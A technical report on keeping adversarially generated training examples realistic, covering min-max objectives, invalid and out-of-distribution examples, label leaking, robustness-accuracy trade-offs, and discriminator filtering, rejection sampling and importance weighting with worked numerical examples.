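# Keeping adversarially generated training data in distribution: discriminator filters, realism penalties and the cost of hard examples

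## Training on examples generated by an adversary

A machine-learning model learns from examples that each pair an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its loss, a score that is high when the model's answer is wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. In adversarial data augmentation, an adversary, which is a second model or a search procedure, supplies some of the examples. It alters real examples or makes new ones to raise the loss of the model in training, here called the target model. Designers train the target model on these examples along with the real ones, hoping that it will fail less often in use.

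An adversary without limits can easily succeed by producing nonsense or questions with the wrong answer attached. Designers mainly use two methods to counter this. A discriminator filter scores each generated example on how closely it resembles the real data and discards those below a threshold. A realism penalty acts earlier, by lowering the adversary's reward as its examples move away from the real data.

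### One turn of the loop

*A-Fast-RCNN* (Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2017) trains an object detector, which finds and names things in photographs, against an adversary. The adversary is a small network that chooses which part of an object to hide. It blanks out part of the detector's internal description of the object, which is easier than painting over pixels. When part of a car is hidden, the label stays "car". The detector classifies what is left, and training adjusts its parameters to lower its loss. The adversary then trains on the choices that hurt the detector most, so the next photographs meet a slightly better detector and an adversary with more recent information about its weaknesses. In every batch of two photographs, the team left one unaltered to stop the detector from fitting itself to the altered ones.

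The adversary helped more when it kept learning. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark, the smallest detector scored 57.0 in mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100, when no regions were hidden. Hiding regions at random gave 57.3, an adversary that stopped learning gave 57.5, and one that kept learning alongside the detector gave 58.5. These gaps are small, but Mounsaveng, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of General Transformations for Data Augmentation*, saw a larger effect in the same direction with small photographs. When they trained the adversary first and the classifier afterwards, images from late in the adversary's training made the classifier less accurate than it was with no augmentation. They suggest that such images are too hard for a classifier that did not train alongside the adversary.

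The adversary can be a plain search instead of a network, as in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018). The method copies each real image and changes the copy's pixels step by step to raise the target model's loss, while a penalty keeps the copy near the original. It then adds the copies to the dataset under the original labels, trains the model on the enlarged dataset, and repeats the process. The adversary needs no separate update because each search runs against the current target model.

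### The min-max objective

Behind all these loops is one formula, or something close to it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the target model's parameters, L for its loss, and p for the data distribution, from which the real examples come. S is the set of changes δ that the adversary may make, such as those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. In the inner maximum, the adversary searches for the permitted change to each real example that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimum, training searches for the parameters that make the average of these highest losses as low as possible.

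An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the adversary may replace a handwritten 7 with either of two altered copies, and there are two candidate parameter settings. Setting A has a loss of 0.1 on the original and 0.3 and 2.4 on the copies. Setting B has a loss of 0.4 on the original and 0.5 and 0.9 on the copies. Ordinary training uses only the loss on the original, so it selects A. The min-max objective uses each setting's highest loss, 2.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so it selects B, even though B is worse on the original image.

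Volpi and colleagues state the problem over whole distributions. The adversary picks a distribution q, and the only rule is that q must lie within a distance ρ of the data distribution:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{q:\,D(q,p)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

This version suits an adversary that invents examples from scratch, because it does not tie each example to a real original. Both versions depend on the limit, S or ρ. *ADA* (2017), which lets an adversary disturb the boxes people draw around objects in photographs, acknowledges that the objective is unreasonable without a limit because the adversary's distribution "can be arbitrarily bad". Wang and colleagues had to cap a second adversary, which rotates parts of objects, at 10 degrees either way. Upside-down objects are usually the hardest to recognise, so without the cap the adversary would have turned everything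 over.

Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this type back to the twentieth-century statistician Abraham Wald. Nobody solves them exactly for a modern network, so the training loop alternates between the two halves of the objective and finds approximate answers. This works better than one might expect, at least for small pixel changes. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the inner search 100,000 times on each of several images, the losses it reached were close together, with no extreme outliers. It is much less clear whether this holds for an adversary that can generate any image.

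### Why generate examples instead of collecting them

Real training examples are often too scarce. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation*, train software that helps solve large scheduling and planning problems. Companies hold the problems worth training on but release only a few, in anonymised form, because a competitor could work out production capacity and costs from them.

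Even a large dataset may lack difficult cases. Wang and colleagues point out that other cars often hide part of a car in a parking garage, but an air conditioner hardly ever does. Collecting more photographs mostly adds more examples of the common case.

A deployed model may also face conditions that it didn't see in training. Volpi and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must cope with weather and cities absent from its training data, and nobody can collect data from a place before knowing that the car will go there. Liu and colleagues test their software on problems five to ten times larger than those it trained on.

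Hard example mining, which takes less compute, skips the adversary and picks out the real examples on which the target model already does badly. Mined examples are realistic because they come from the dataset, but mining cannot produce examples that the dataset does not contain. Wang and colleagues compared their adversary with a mining method. The adversary scored higher on the 2007 version of the benchmark (71.4 to 69.9) but lower on the 2012 version (69.0 to 69.8). A combination of one detector of each type scored 71.7 on the 2012 version, better than two detectors trained with mining (71.2) or two trained with the adversary (70.2). Detectors therefore seem to learn somewhat different things from the two methods.

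One can also generate examples without looking for hard ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that adds a fixed number of varied copies of every real example, whatever their loss. This is a serious alternative because variety alone can account for much of the benefit. Mounsaveng and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 80.1% with a generator trained only to produce varied images of the right class. Also rewarding the generator for fooling the classifier raised accuracy to 80.5%. In the detector experiment, by contrast, most of the gain came from seeking hard examples, with random hiding accounting for only 0.3 of the 1.5 points.

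### Hard, out-of-distribution and invalid examples

Suppose the target model reads handwritten digits, and the adversary has come back with three images on which its loss is high.

One example is a hastily written 7 with a top stroke so short that it could pass for a 1. People do write like this, and a careful reader would still call it a 7, so the target model ought to learn this hard example.

Another is a character from a script that isn't in the model's training data, such as Tamil. The adversary made it by progressively distorting a 7, and it still carries the label 7. It is an out-of-distribution example, meaning it has very low probability under the data distribution.

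An adversary can turn a 4 into a 9 by closing the top, while leaving the label at 4. The example is then invalid, because a model that correctly answers "9" will be trained to answer "4" instead. Mounsaveng and colleagues found that some of the digits their generator altered looked almost like another number. They regard these as the most informative examples because they are close to the border between classes. That may well be true as long as the digit doesn't cross the border.

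Loss alone does not separate hard, mislabelled and out-of-distribution examples. In *Alleviating Noisy-label Effects in Image Classification via Probability Transition Matrix* (2021), hard and mislabelled images have nearly the same loss, around 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and around 1.7 on a collection of skin-lesion images. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) concludes that cleaning a dataset by deleting its high-loss examples will delete valuable hard ones too. The model's confidence is little better, since according to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) it tends to be low both for inputs the model gets wrong and for out-of-distribution inputs. Mining existing data for hard examples has a mild form of the same problem. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021), a search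 for the highest-loss photographs turned up one that contained a tie but was labelled as having none. Such examples were rare in that search, but an adversary can generate them.

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the distinction a formal basis. Its "atypical" examples, which are close to hard examples in this report's sense, lie in regions where the data distribution has a small but positive probability. Its outliers lie where that probability is zero. Mislabelling changes the probability of a label given the input but leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. A safeguard that checks only the picture will therefore pass the 4 that became a 9, because it is an ordinary picture of a 9. Catching the error requires checking the picture and label together. The paper suggests filtering outliers but keeping atypical examples and perhaps collecting more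 of them.

The categories overlap, though. The Tamil character is invalid as well as out of distribution, because no digit is the right answer. A brass 7 on a front door is out of distribution for a model trained only on digits written in pen on paper, but it is a valid 7, and useful if the model will ever have to read door numbers. Volpi and colleagues want their adversary to produce examples like the brass 7, which a rule that removes everything unusual would remove first.

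Unfamiliar examples do not always produce a high loss or low confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Conversely, an in-distribution picture can be so ambiguous that any model would have low confidence.

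### What "in distribution" means

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows common usage in calling data in distribution when they are consistent with the distribution that produced the training data. This definition describes collections of data and is harder to apply to a single image, because nobody can observe the data distribution. We have only a finite dataset, perhaps 60,000 digits, and a new digit will match none of them pixel for pixel. Calling the new digit in distribution is therefore a guess that the process that produced the 60,000 could also have produced it.

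Deciding whether an example is in distribution requires a boundary, and the data do not determine one. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, observe that for any continuous distribution, infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability. For the standard bell curve, one such region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Another is everything above −1.64. A third is everything except the values between about −0.06 and 0.06, which would make the most typical values the outliers.

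The usual solution is to take the region where probability density is highest. But density depends on how the data are described. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) shows this by rewriting a bell-curve variable x as y = e^(−x), which loses no information. On the original scale, the density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.05 at x = 2, so the second point looks about seven times rarer. Rewriting multiplies the density at each point by e^x, which is 1 at x = 0 and about 7.4 at x = 2. Both densities are now 0.40, so neither point looks rarer.

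Comparing two distributions avoids this problem. If the adversary's examples follow a bell curve centred on 1, the density ratio p(x)/q(x) at x = 2 is 0.054/0.242, or 0.22. Rewriting multiplies both densities by 7.4, so the ratio stays at 0.22. This is a good reason to ask how much more likely an example is under the real data than under the adversary, instead of how rare it is. The exact ratio has this property, but a network that estimates the ratio from limited data still works better with some descriptions than with others.

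Whether an example counts as out of distribution can depend on how it is described. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group it had never seen, such as every compound of one element. In the numerical descriptions that the models used, most of the tests fell within regions that the training data covered well, and the models did well on them, even though most people would call these compounds out of distribution. One network explained over 95% of the variation in 85% of the tests that left out a single element, with exceptions including hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Such predictions would have been impossible if the description had given each element an arbitrary code, with no information about how elements resemble each other.

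*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) finds no clear line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data and calls the choice of where to draw it subjective. In its experiment with image brightness, accuracy had fallen by about 13% at the second level of change, but the model still got more than 80% of the images right. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of "out-of-distribution" and warn that people may believe they have made general progress when they have made progress on only one.

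In adversarial training, "in distribution" always means close to a particular dataset, under a particular description of the examples and within a chosen cut-off. Volpi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use the target model's internal features as the description. Those features often track meaning better than raw pixels do, but they change as the target model trains, so the same generated example can count as near the data in one round and far from it in a later one.

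## How an unchecked adversary leaves the data distribution, and what that does to the model

For a classifier, loss is usually −log P, where P is the probability that the target model gives to the label attached to the example. The loss is 0.11 when P is 90% and 3.91 when P is 2%. An adversary that maximises loss can therefore lower P either by producing a difficult picture or by producing one with the wrong label.

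Suppose the adversary can choose among three altered digits. The table gives invented losses for a weak target model and for a later version that reads digits much better but has not trained on these three.

| Altered digit | Label | Loss, weak model | Loss, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 with a very short top stroke | 7 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| A grey smudge that was once a 7 | 7 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
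| A 4 with its top closed, now a 9 | 4 | 1.20 | 3.91 |

The better model has learned to recognise short-topped 7s, so the hard example is now of almost no use to the adversary. Learning more about digits doesn't help with the smudge. With ten classes and no evidence, the model can only give each class 10%, so the loss stays at 2.30 however good the model becomes. The loss on the false 4 rises as the model improves, because a better model gives a higher probability to 9. Selecting by loss therefore favours invalid examples more and more as training succeeds.

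The min-max objective doesn't prevent this, because it includes the label y but no check that y is still correct after the adversary's change. It relies on the set of permitted changes, S, being small enough that none of them alters the correct answer.

### Changed answers and impossible tasks

That assumption can fail even for handwritten digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited digits by hand, changing no pixel's value by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and showed the results to 40 people. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the answers agreed on a digit other than the original. With a limit of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used for digits, hand editing succeeded 26% of the time.

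One model they tested came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within the 0.4 limit could change its answer from the original label. The proof was correct, but the behaviour it guaranteed was wrong, because some changes within that limit alter which digit people see. On the hand-edited digits, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training had a similar effect. On edits within the 0.3 limit that had changed people's answer, an undefended network gave the new answer 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' network never did.

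Tramèr and colleagues made these images specifically to change the answer, so the images show that the permitted region contains invalid examples, but not that an adversary seeking high loss will find them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) show that such an adversary does find them. They attacked their own classifier, the most robust on CIFAR-10 at the time, with a standard set of loss-raising searches that could move each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The attack fooled the classifier on 2,629 of 10,000 test images.

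Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to name the object in each of the 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four were right, or if one person was right and highly confident. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the picture showed the wrong class so clearly that most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. The other 61% showed no clear object, like the smudge in the table, so the adversary had made the task impossible. An adversary that hides parts of objects, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, could also make the task impossible by hiding the whole object.

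Three raters from one team are a small sample. CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of the originals too, but accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack caused much of the confusion. The team also saw early signs that the attacks used during training produce invalid images. They cite earlier research which found that images made to fool a robust network fool people more readily than images made to fool an ordinary one, which is consistent with the table.

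### Regions without data

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the dataset has only 60,000 images. Training determines how the target model behaves near those images but leaves its behaviour on almost all other inputs arbitrary. A search that raises the loss step by step will tend to find those other inputs, even if a person still sees a frog. In a driving simulator, the equivalent is a vehicle following a path that no driver would take.

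*Reducing Accuracy Gap in Adversarial Training by Discriminating Adversarial Samples* measures this with a discriminator. The adversarial images came from projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Mądry and colleagues used, which takes repeated small steps to raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The discriminator classified 99.4% of these images as outside the natural distribution, compared with 1.7% of unaltered images. When the researchers exaggerated the features the discriminator relied on, they saw checkerboard patterns and sudden jumps in pixel values.

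The discriminator's 99.4% score probably overstates how strange the altered images are, because it had trained on similar noise. Still, it could hardly have scored so high unless they differed consistently from real images. The paper argues that training on the altered images moves the boundary between classes to fit regions where real images are rare, which makes it fit worse where they are common.

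### Clues left in the image

An adversary can also leave traces that give away the answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, came across this while training a network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. One of their attacks changes the image in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

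The attack moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction would raise the loss. Because the attack uses the true label y, the pattern of noise depends on the label. The network learned to infer the label from the noise, and became much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. It disappeared when they used an attack that did not need the true label, or a many-step attack, which left a less predictable pattern. They also rechecked an older digit classifier and found that it had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed.

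Such examples come from a weak adversary that makes the same kind of change every time. Maximising loss does not favour them, since the target model soon learns to handle them. The model uses training time to learn a skill that is useless for ordinary photographs, and it looks robust in any test that uses the same attack.

### Correct labels can still do damage

A 9 labelled "4" makes a classifier worse, but extra examples can also raise the error on the original distribution when every label is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this with an example that has only three inputs and two training points.

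Suppose the true rule is y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, with no noise and invented weights (4, 0, 1). The only real training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with correct answer 1. It fixes the third weight at 1 but does not constrain the other two. As is common, the learner picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data, which are (0, 0, 1). The second weight is right by luck, and the first is too low by 4.

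Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 4, requires the first two weights to sum to 4. The smallest pair that does so is 2 and 2, so the learner's new weights are (2, 2, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now too high by 2.

How much each mistake matters depends on the real data. Write λ₁ and λ₂ for the average squares of x₁ and x₂ under the data distribution, and assume that the inputs are uncorrelated. The average squared error is then

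$$\text{before: } 4^2\lambda_1 = 16\lambda_1 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } 2^2\lambda_1 + 2^2\lambda_2 = 4\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$$

If both averages are 1, the extra example lowers the error from 16 to 8. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10, it raises the error from 16 to 44. With these weights, the extra example does harm whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. For other weights with θ₁ + θ₂ positive, the condition for harm is

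$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

The learner spread its correction evenly over two inputs, although real examples vary far more in one than in the other. A third example, (1, 0, 0) with the answer 4, would correct the error, because only the true weights fit all three points. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra examples never raise the error in this setting if the data determine every weight or the real inputs vary equally in all directions.

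The same paper reports a pattern in neural networks that fits this account. On CIFAR-10, a network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. The paper also tests robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels unlabelled images and a second model trains adversarially on those and the originals. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy rose to 91.8% and accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. This recovered much of the lost clean accuracy but not all of it, since ordinary training with the same extra images reached 96.4%.

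The kind of change also matters. When the adversary could only rotate and shift the pictures, picking the worst of ten random attempts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. These examples may have done no harm because real photographs also vary in angle and position.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression (2020)* derives a trade-off between ordinary and adversarial error that no algorithm can avoid, however much data it has. This seems to contradict the idea that enough data would remove the increase in ordinary error caused by adversarial training, but the two results assume different adversaries. Under a linear rule, moving the input usually changes the correct answer, so an adversary that keeps the old answer produces a mislabelled example. Raghunathan and colleagues exclude such changes. More data can therefore be expected to repair the damage from valid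 examples, but not from invalid ones.

### Different feature statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between the distributions of clean and adversarial images. They trace part of the loss to batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones, a batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2, which is wrong for both kinds of image.

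Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers. Clean images pass through the main set and adversarial images through an auxiliary set, and the rest of the network trains on both. After training, the team discards the auxiliary set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs for three networks that Xie and colleagues trained each way.

| Network | Clean images only | Adversarial images added, shared normalisation | Adversarial images added, separate normalisation |
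|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

Adversarial images lowered the two ResNets' accuracy with shared normalisation statistics but raised it with separate ones. EfficientNet-B7, the strongest of the three models, improved either way, and separating the statistics added only 0.1 points. Separation helped more on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. There, EfficientNet-B7 scored 37.7% with clean training, 40.4% with shared normalisation and 44.7% with AdvProp's separate statistics.

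Running clean photographs through the auxiliary layers also measured the mismatch directly. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% in the smallest EfficientNet and from 85.2% to 83.3% in the largest. The rest of the network was the same, so the drop shows how differently the two sets of layers treat features. It was smaller in the larger network, which seems better able to represent clean and adversarial images in the same way.

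A stronger adversary makes the mismatch worse. When the limit on pixel changes was raised from 4 to 6 (out of 255), EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose to 85.3% with separate layers but fell to 85.0% with shared ones. The smallest network did best with a limit of 1. AdvProp is designed to improve accuracy on ordinary and difficult photographs, and these gains do not show that the network would withstand an attack.

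Kurakin and colleagues had earlier explained the mixed results differently. They thought adversarial examples mainly stop a model from overfitting, which helps when the dataset is small and hurts when the model already underfits. That would also explain why larger networks benefit more, but not why separate normalisation layers help so much in the ResNets.

### Stopping the attack early

Another remedy is to make the adversary less aggressive. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that an ordinary PGD attack continues after the target model has given a wrong answer. By the last of its ten steps, an altered example can lie deep among the real examples of another class. The model must then give different answers to examples it represents almost identically. In a small network that separated two CIFAR-10 classes cleanly,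 their internal features became heavily mixed after a full attack.

Their friendly adversarial training stops the search as soon as the model misclassifies the example, or up to three steps later. Where the ordinary adversary looks for the highest loss in the permitted region, the friendly one looks for the lowest loss that still fools the model by a margin ρ:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} L(\theta,x',y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta,x',y) - \min_{k} L(\theta,x',k) \ge \rho$$

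Here x′ ranges over the permitted changes to x, and k ranges over the possible labels. If the model classifies a slightly altered 4 as a 9, the search stops before it closes the top of the 4. A few steps are enough early in training, but the search needs more as the model becomes more robust, so the examples get harder without anyone setting a schedule.

On CIFAR-10, friendly training raised clean accuracy to 89.34%, from 87.30% with ordinary adversarial training, and accuracy under a 20-step attack went from 45.80% to 46.13%. The figures for ordinary training come from another paper, so the 0.33-point difference under attack means little. Doubling the limit on pixel changes during friendly training gave 87.00% on clean images and 49.86% under attack. In further tests, letting the search run more than about two steps past the model's first mistake kept lowering clean accuracy without improving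 robustness.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that the most extreme examples added very little robustness relative to how much they lowered clean accuracy. It does not support their conclusion that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy at all, since 89.34% is still about six points below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues got from ordinary training of a similar network.

### Larger models and more data

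Models and datasets have grown a great deal since these experiments. If the harm to the model came only from too little data, it should have shrunk.

The best classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 used 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% in 2020. But the best ordinary classifiers had also improved, to nearly 100% on clean images, so a gap of about six points remained.

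Adversarial training appears to reduce accuracy on clean images more on ImageNet. *Generalist++ (2025)* reports clean accuracy of 64.02% for a ResNet-50 after standard adversarial training, and 65.48% with its own method. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 76.7% with ordinary training. The set-ups differ, so the gap of 11 to 13 points is only a rough estimate of the drop.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers (2026)* finds that more training examples improve both clean and robust accuracy in a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. This agrees with Raghunathan and colleagues about the value of data. However, the paper compares adversarially trained models only with one another, so it does not measure how far they fall short of ordinary ones. *Double Visual Defense (2025)* uses adversarial training in models that handle both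 images and text, from initial training onward, and reports that they remain broadly useful. That is encouraging, but usefulness across many tasks is a looser standard than matching an ordinary model's accuracy.

In April 2026 researchers were still treating the loss of clean accuracy as an open problem. Using a small network and CIFAR-10, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible in *Robust Alignment*. They picked out training images so close to the border between classes that an attack of a tenth of the usual strength could fool the model. Weakening or removing the attack on these images barely affected robustness, and a suitable reduction in its strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images sharply reduced robustness.

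This fits poorly with Mounsaveng and colleagues' view that examples near the border are the most informative, though nothing keeps a full-strength attack from pushing examples past it.

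## What a discriminator measures and how a threshold filters

A discriminator filter screens examples after the adversary has generated them, whereas friendly training and weaker attacks limit how far the adversary searches. The discriminator classifies examples as "real" (from the dataset) or "generated" (from the adversary). Its score D(x) is the probability it assigns to "real", and the filter keeps a generated example x if D(x) is at least the threshold τ.

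### From the score to the density ratio

Designers usually train the discriminator on equal numbers of real and generated examples with cross-entropy loss, which is −log D(x) for a real example and −log(1 − D(x)) for a generated one. Real examples occur at x in proportion to p(x) and generated ones in proportion to q(x), so that point adds to the average loss an amount proportional to

$$-p(x)\log D(x) - q(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

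This is lowest where p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives the best possible score:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this when they introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains to fool a discriminator. If real examples are three times as dense as generated ones at x, the best score is 0.75. Rearranging the formula turns the filter's threshold into a density ratio:

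$$D^*(x)\ge\tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\ge\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

A threshold of 0.5 keeps examples that are at least as likely under the data distribution as under the adversary's. At 0.9 they must be nine times as likely, and at 0.1 only a ninth as likely.

The result depends on the loss. The score from a linear loss, like the one in Liu and colleagues' solver system, cannot be converted to a ratio this way.

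A score near 1 means that the adversary produces an example much less often than it occurs in the real world, so even a rare example can score that high. The reverse matters more for hard examples, which score low when the adversary overproduces them, however natural they look. If an adversary makes short-topped 7s 20 times as often as people write them, an optimal discriminator gives a short-topped 7 a score of 1/21, or about 0.05.

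The discriminator can catch the 4 that became a 9 only if it also receives the label as input. It then estimates p(x,y)/q(x,y), which is low for a 9 labelled "4". Smutny (2025) tried a simpler method, training a separate GAN discriminator for each handwritten digit. The one for 0 gave real 0s clearly higher scores than other digits. The one for 4 scored 1s and 9s above real 4s, so it would probably have passed the false 4. However, Smutny trained each discriminator against a generator's imitations of one digit, not against mislabelled digits from an adversary.

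### A worked example

Let each example be a single number x, with the target model's loss rising as x rises. The real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The adversary produces N(2,1), so its examples are harder on average. The density ratio is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}=e^{\,2-2x}$$

The filter therefore keeps every x up to a cut-off:

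$$x\le 1-\tfrac12\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The table shows the filter's results at four thresholds. The last column gives the share of real examples that would pass the same filter.

| Threshold τ | Lowest ratio kept | Highest x kept | Adversary's examples kept | Average x of those kept | Real examples that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.26 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.47 | 84% |
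| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 8% | 0.13 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | −0.10 | 2% | −0.46 | 46% |

The threshold removes the hardest examples first, because the adversary produces high-loss examples more often than they occur naturally, which lowers their density ratio. The same will happen with any adversary that favours examples more strongly as their loss increases.

A threshold of 0.5 discards everything above x = 1, where 16% of the real data lie. The adversary's average example, x = 2, scores only 0.12, although about 2% of real examples are at least that hard. If the threshold is above roughly 0.76, the surviving examples are easier on average than the real data, so adding them makes the training set easier.

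A better discriminator would not help here, because these figures already assume a perfect one. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) gives a general lower limit on filter errors. The share of real examples that a filter rejects plus the share of generated examples that it passes is at least 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Here the distance is 0.68, so the two shares must add up to at least 32%. A threshold of 0.5 reaches that limit by rejecting 16% of real examples and passing 16% of generated ones. If the adversary's distribution matched the data exactly, the limit would be 100%, and no filter could do better than random guessing.

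### Rejection sampling

A hard threshold treats an example just below the cut-off very differently from one just above it. Rejection sampling instead keeps each generated example with a probability proportional to its density ratio:

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

M is the largest value that the ratio takes anywhere, so the probability never exceeds 1. The surviving examples follow the data distribution exactly. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) points out that a threshold cannot do this in general. When the adversary produces a kind of example too often, the filter should keep only some of them, but a threshold keeps all or none.

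Exact rejection sampling is often impractical. In the worked example it is impossible, because e^(2−2x) grows without limit as x falls, so M does not exist. Azadi and colleagues applied the method to a GAN trained on ImageNet and estimated M from 10,000 samples. At first, 98.9% of generated images had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. They then added an adjustable constant that raises the acceptance rate but makes the correction inexact. In a small test with 25 clusters of points, their method raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 70% to 90% and lost none of the clusters that the generator had covered.

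Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, ask which rule brings the surviving examples closest to the data when a designer must keep a fixed share of them. For a finite set of possible examples they prove that the answer is

$$a(x)=\min\left(c\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\;1\right)$$

with c chosen to give the required share. This holds for a whole family of distance measures, including KL divergence.

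In the worked example, setting c = 0.30 makes the random rule keep 16% of the examples, the same share as a threshold of 0.5. It keeps every example below x = 0.4 and a decreasing share above that, falling to 4% at x = 2. About 30% of the kept examples lie above x = 1, where the threshold keeps none, and the average x is 0.69, compared with 0.47 under the threshold. So for the same number of examples, the random rule gives a harder set that is also closer to the real data. This is a good reason not to use a hard threshold when the ratios are reliable. With unreliable ratios, the random rule will occasionally keep an example that the discriminator correctly scored very low.

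### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps every generated example and multiplies each one's loss by the density ratio, so an unlikely example has less influence on training. In the worked example, the weight is 7.4 at x = 0, 0.14 at x = 2 and 0.02 at x = 3.

*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and only 20 examples of each. A classifier trained on the real characters scored 66.0%. Adding generated characters at full weight left the score unchanged, while weighting them by the estimated ratio raised it to 68.2%. However, the generator in this experiment was trained to produce realistic characters, not ones with high loss.

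The drawback is that a few examples can end up with most of the weight. A common measure of this divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, 10,000 examples from the adversary in the worked example are equivalent to only about 180 equally weighted ones, because most of them lie where the ratio is small.

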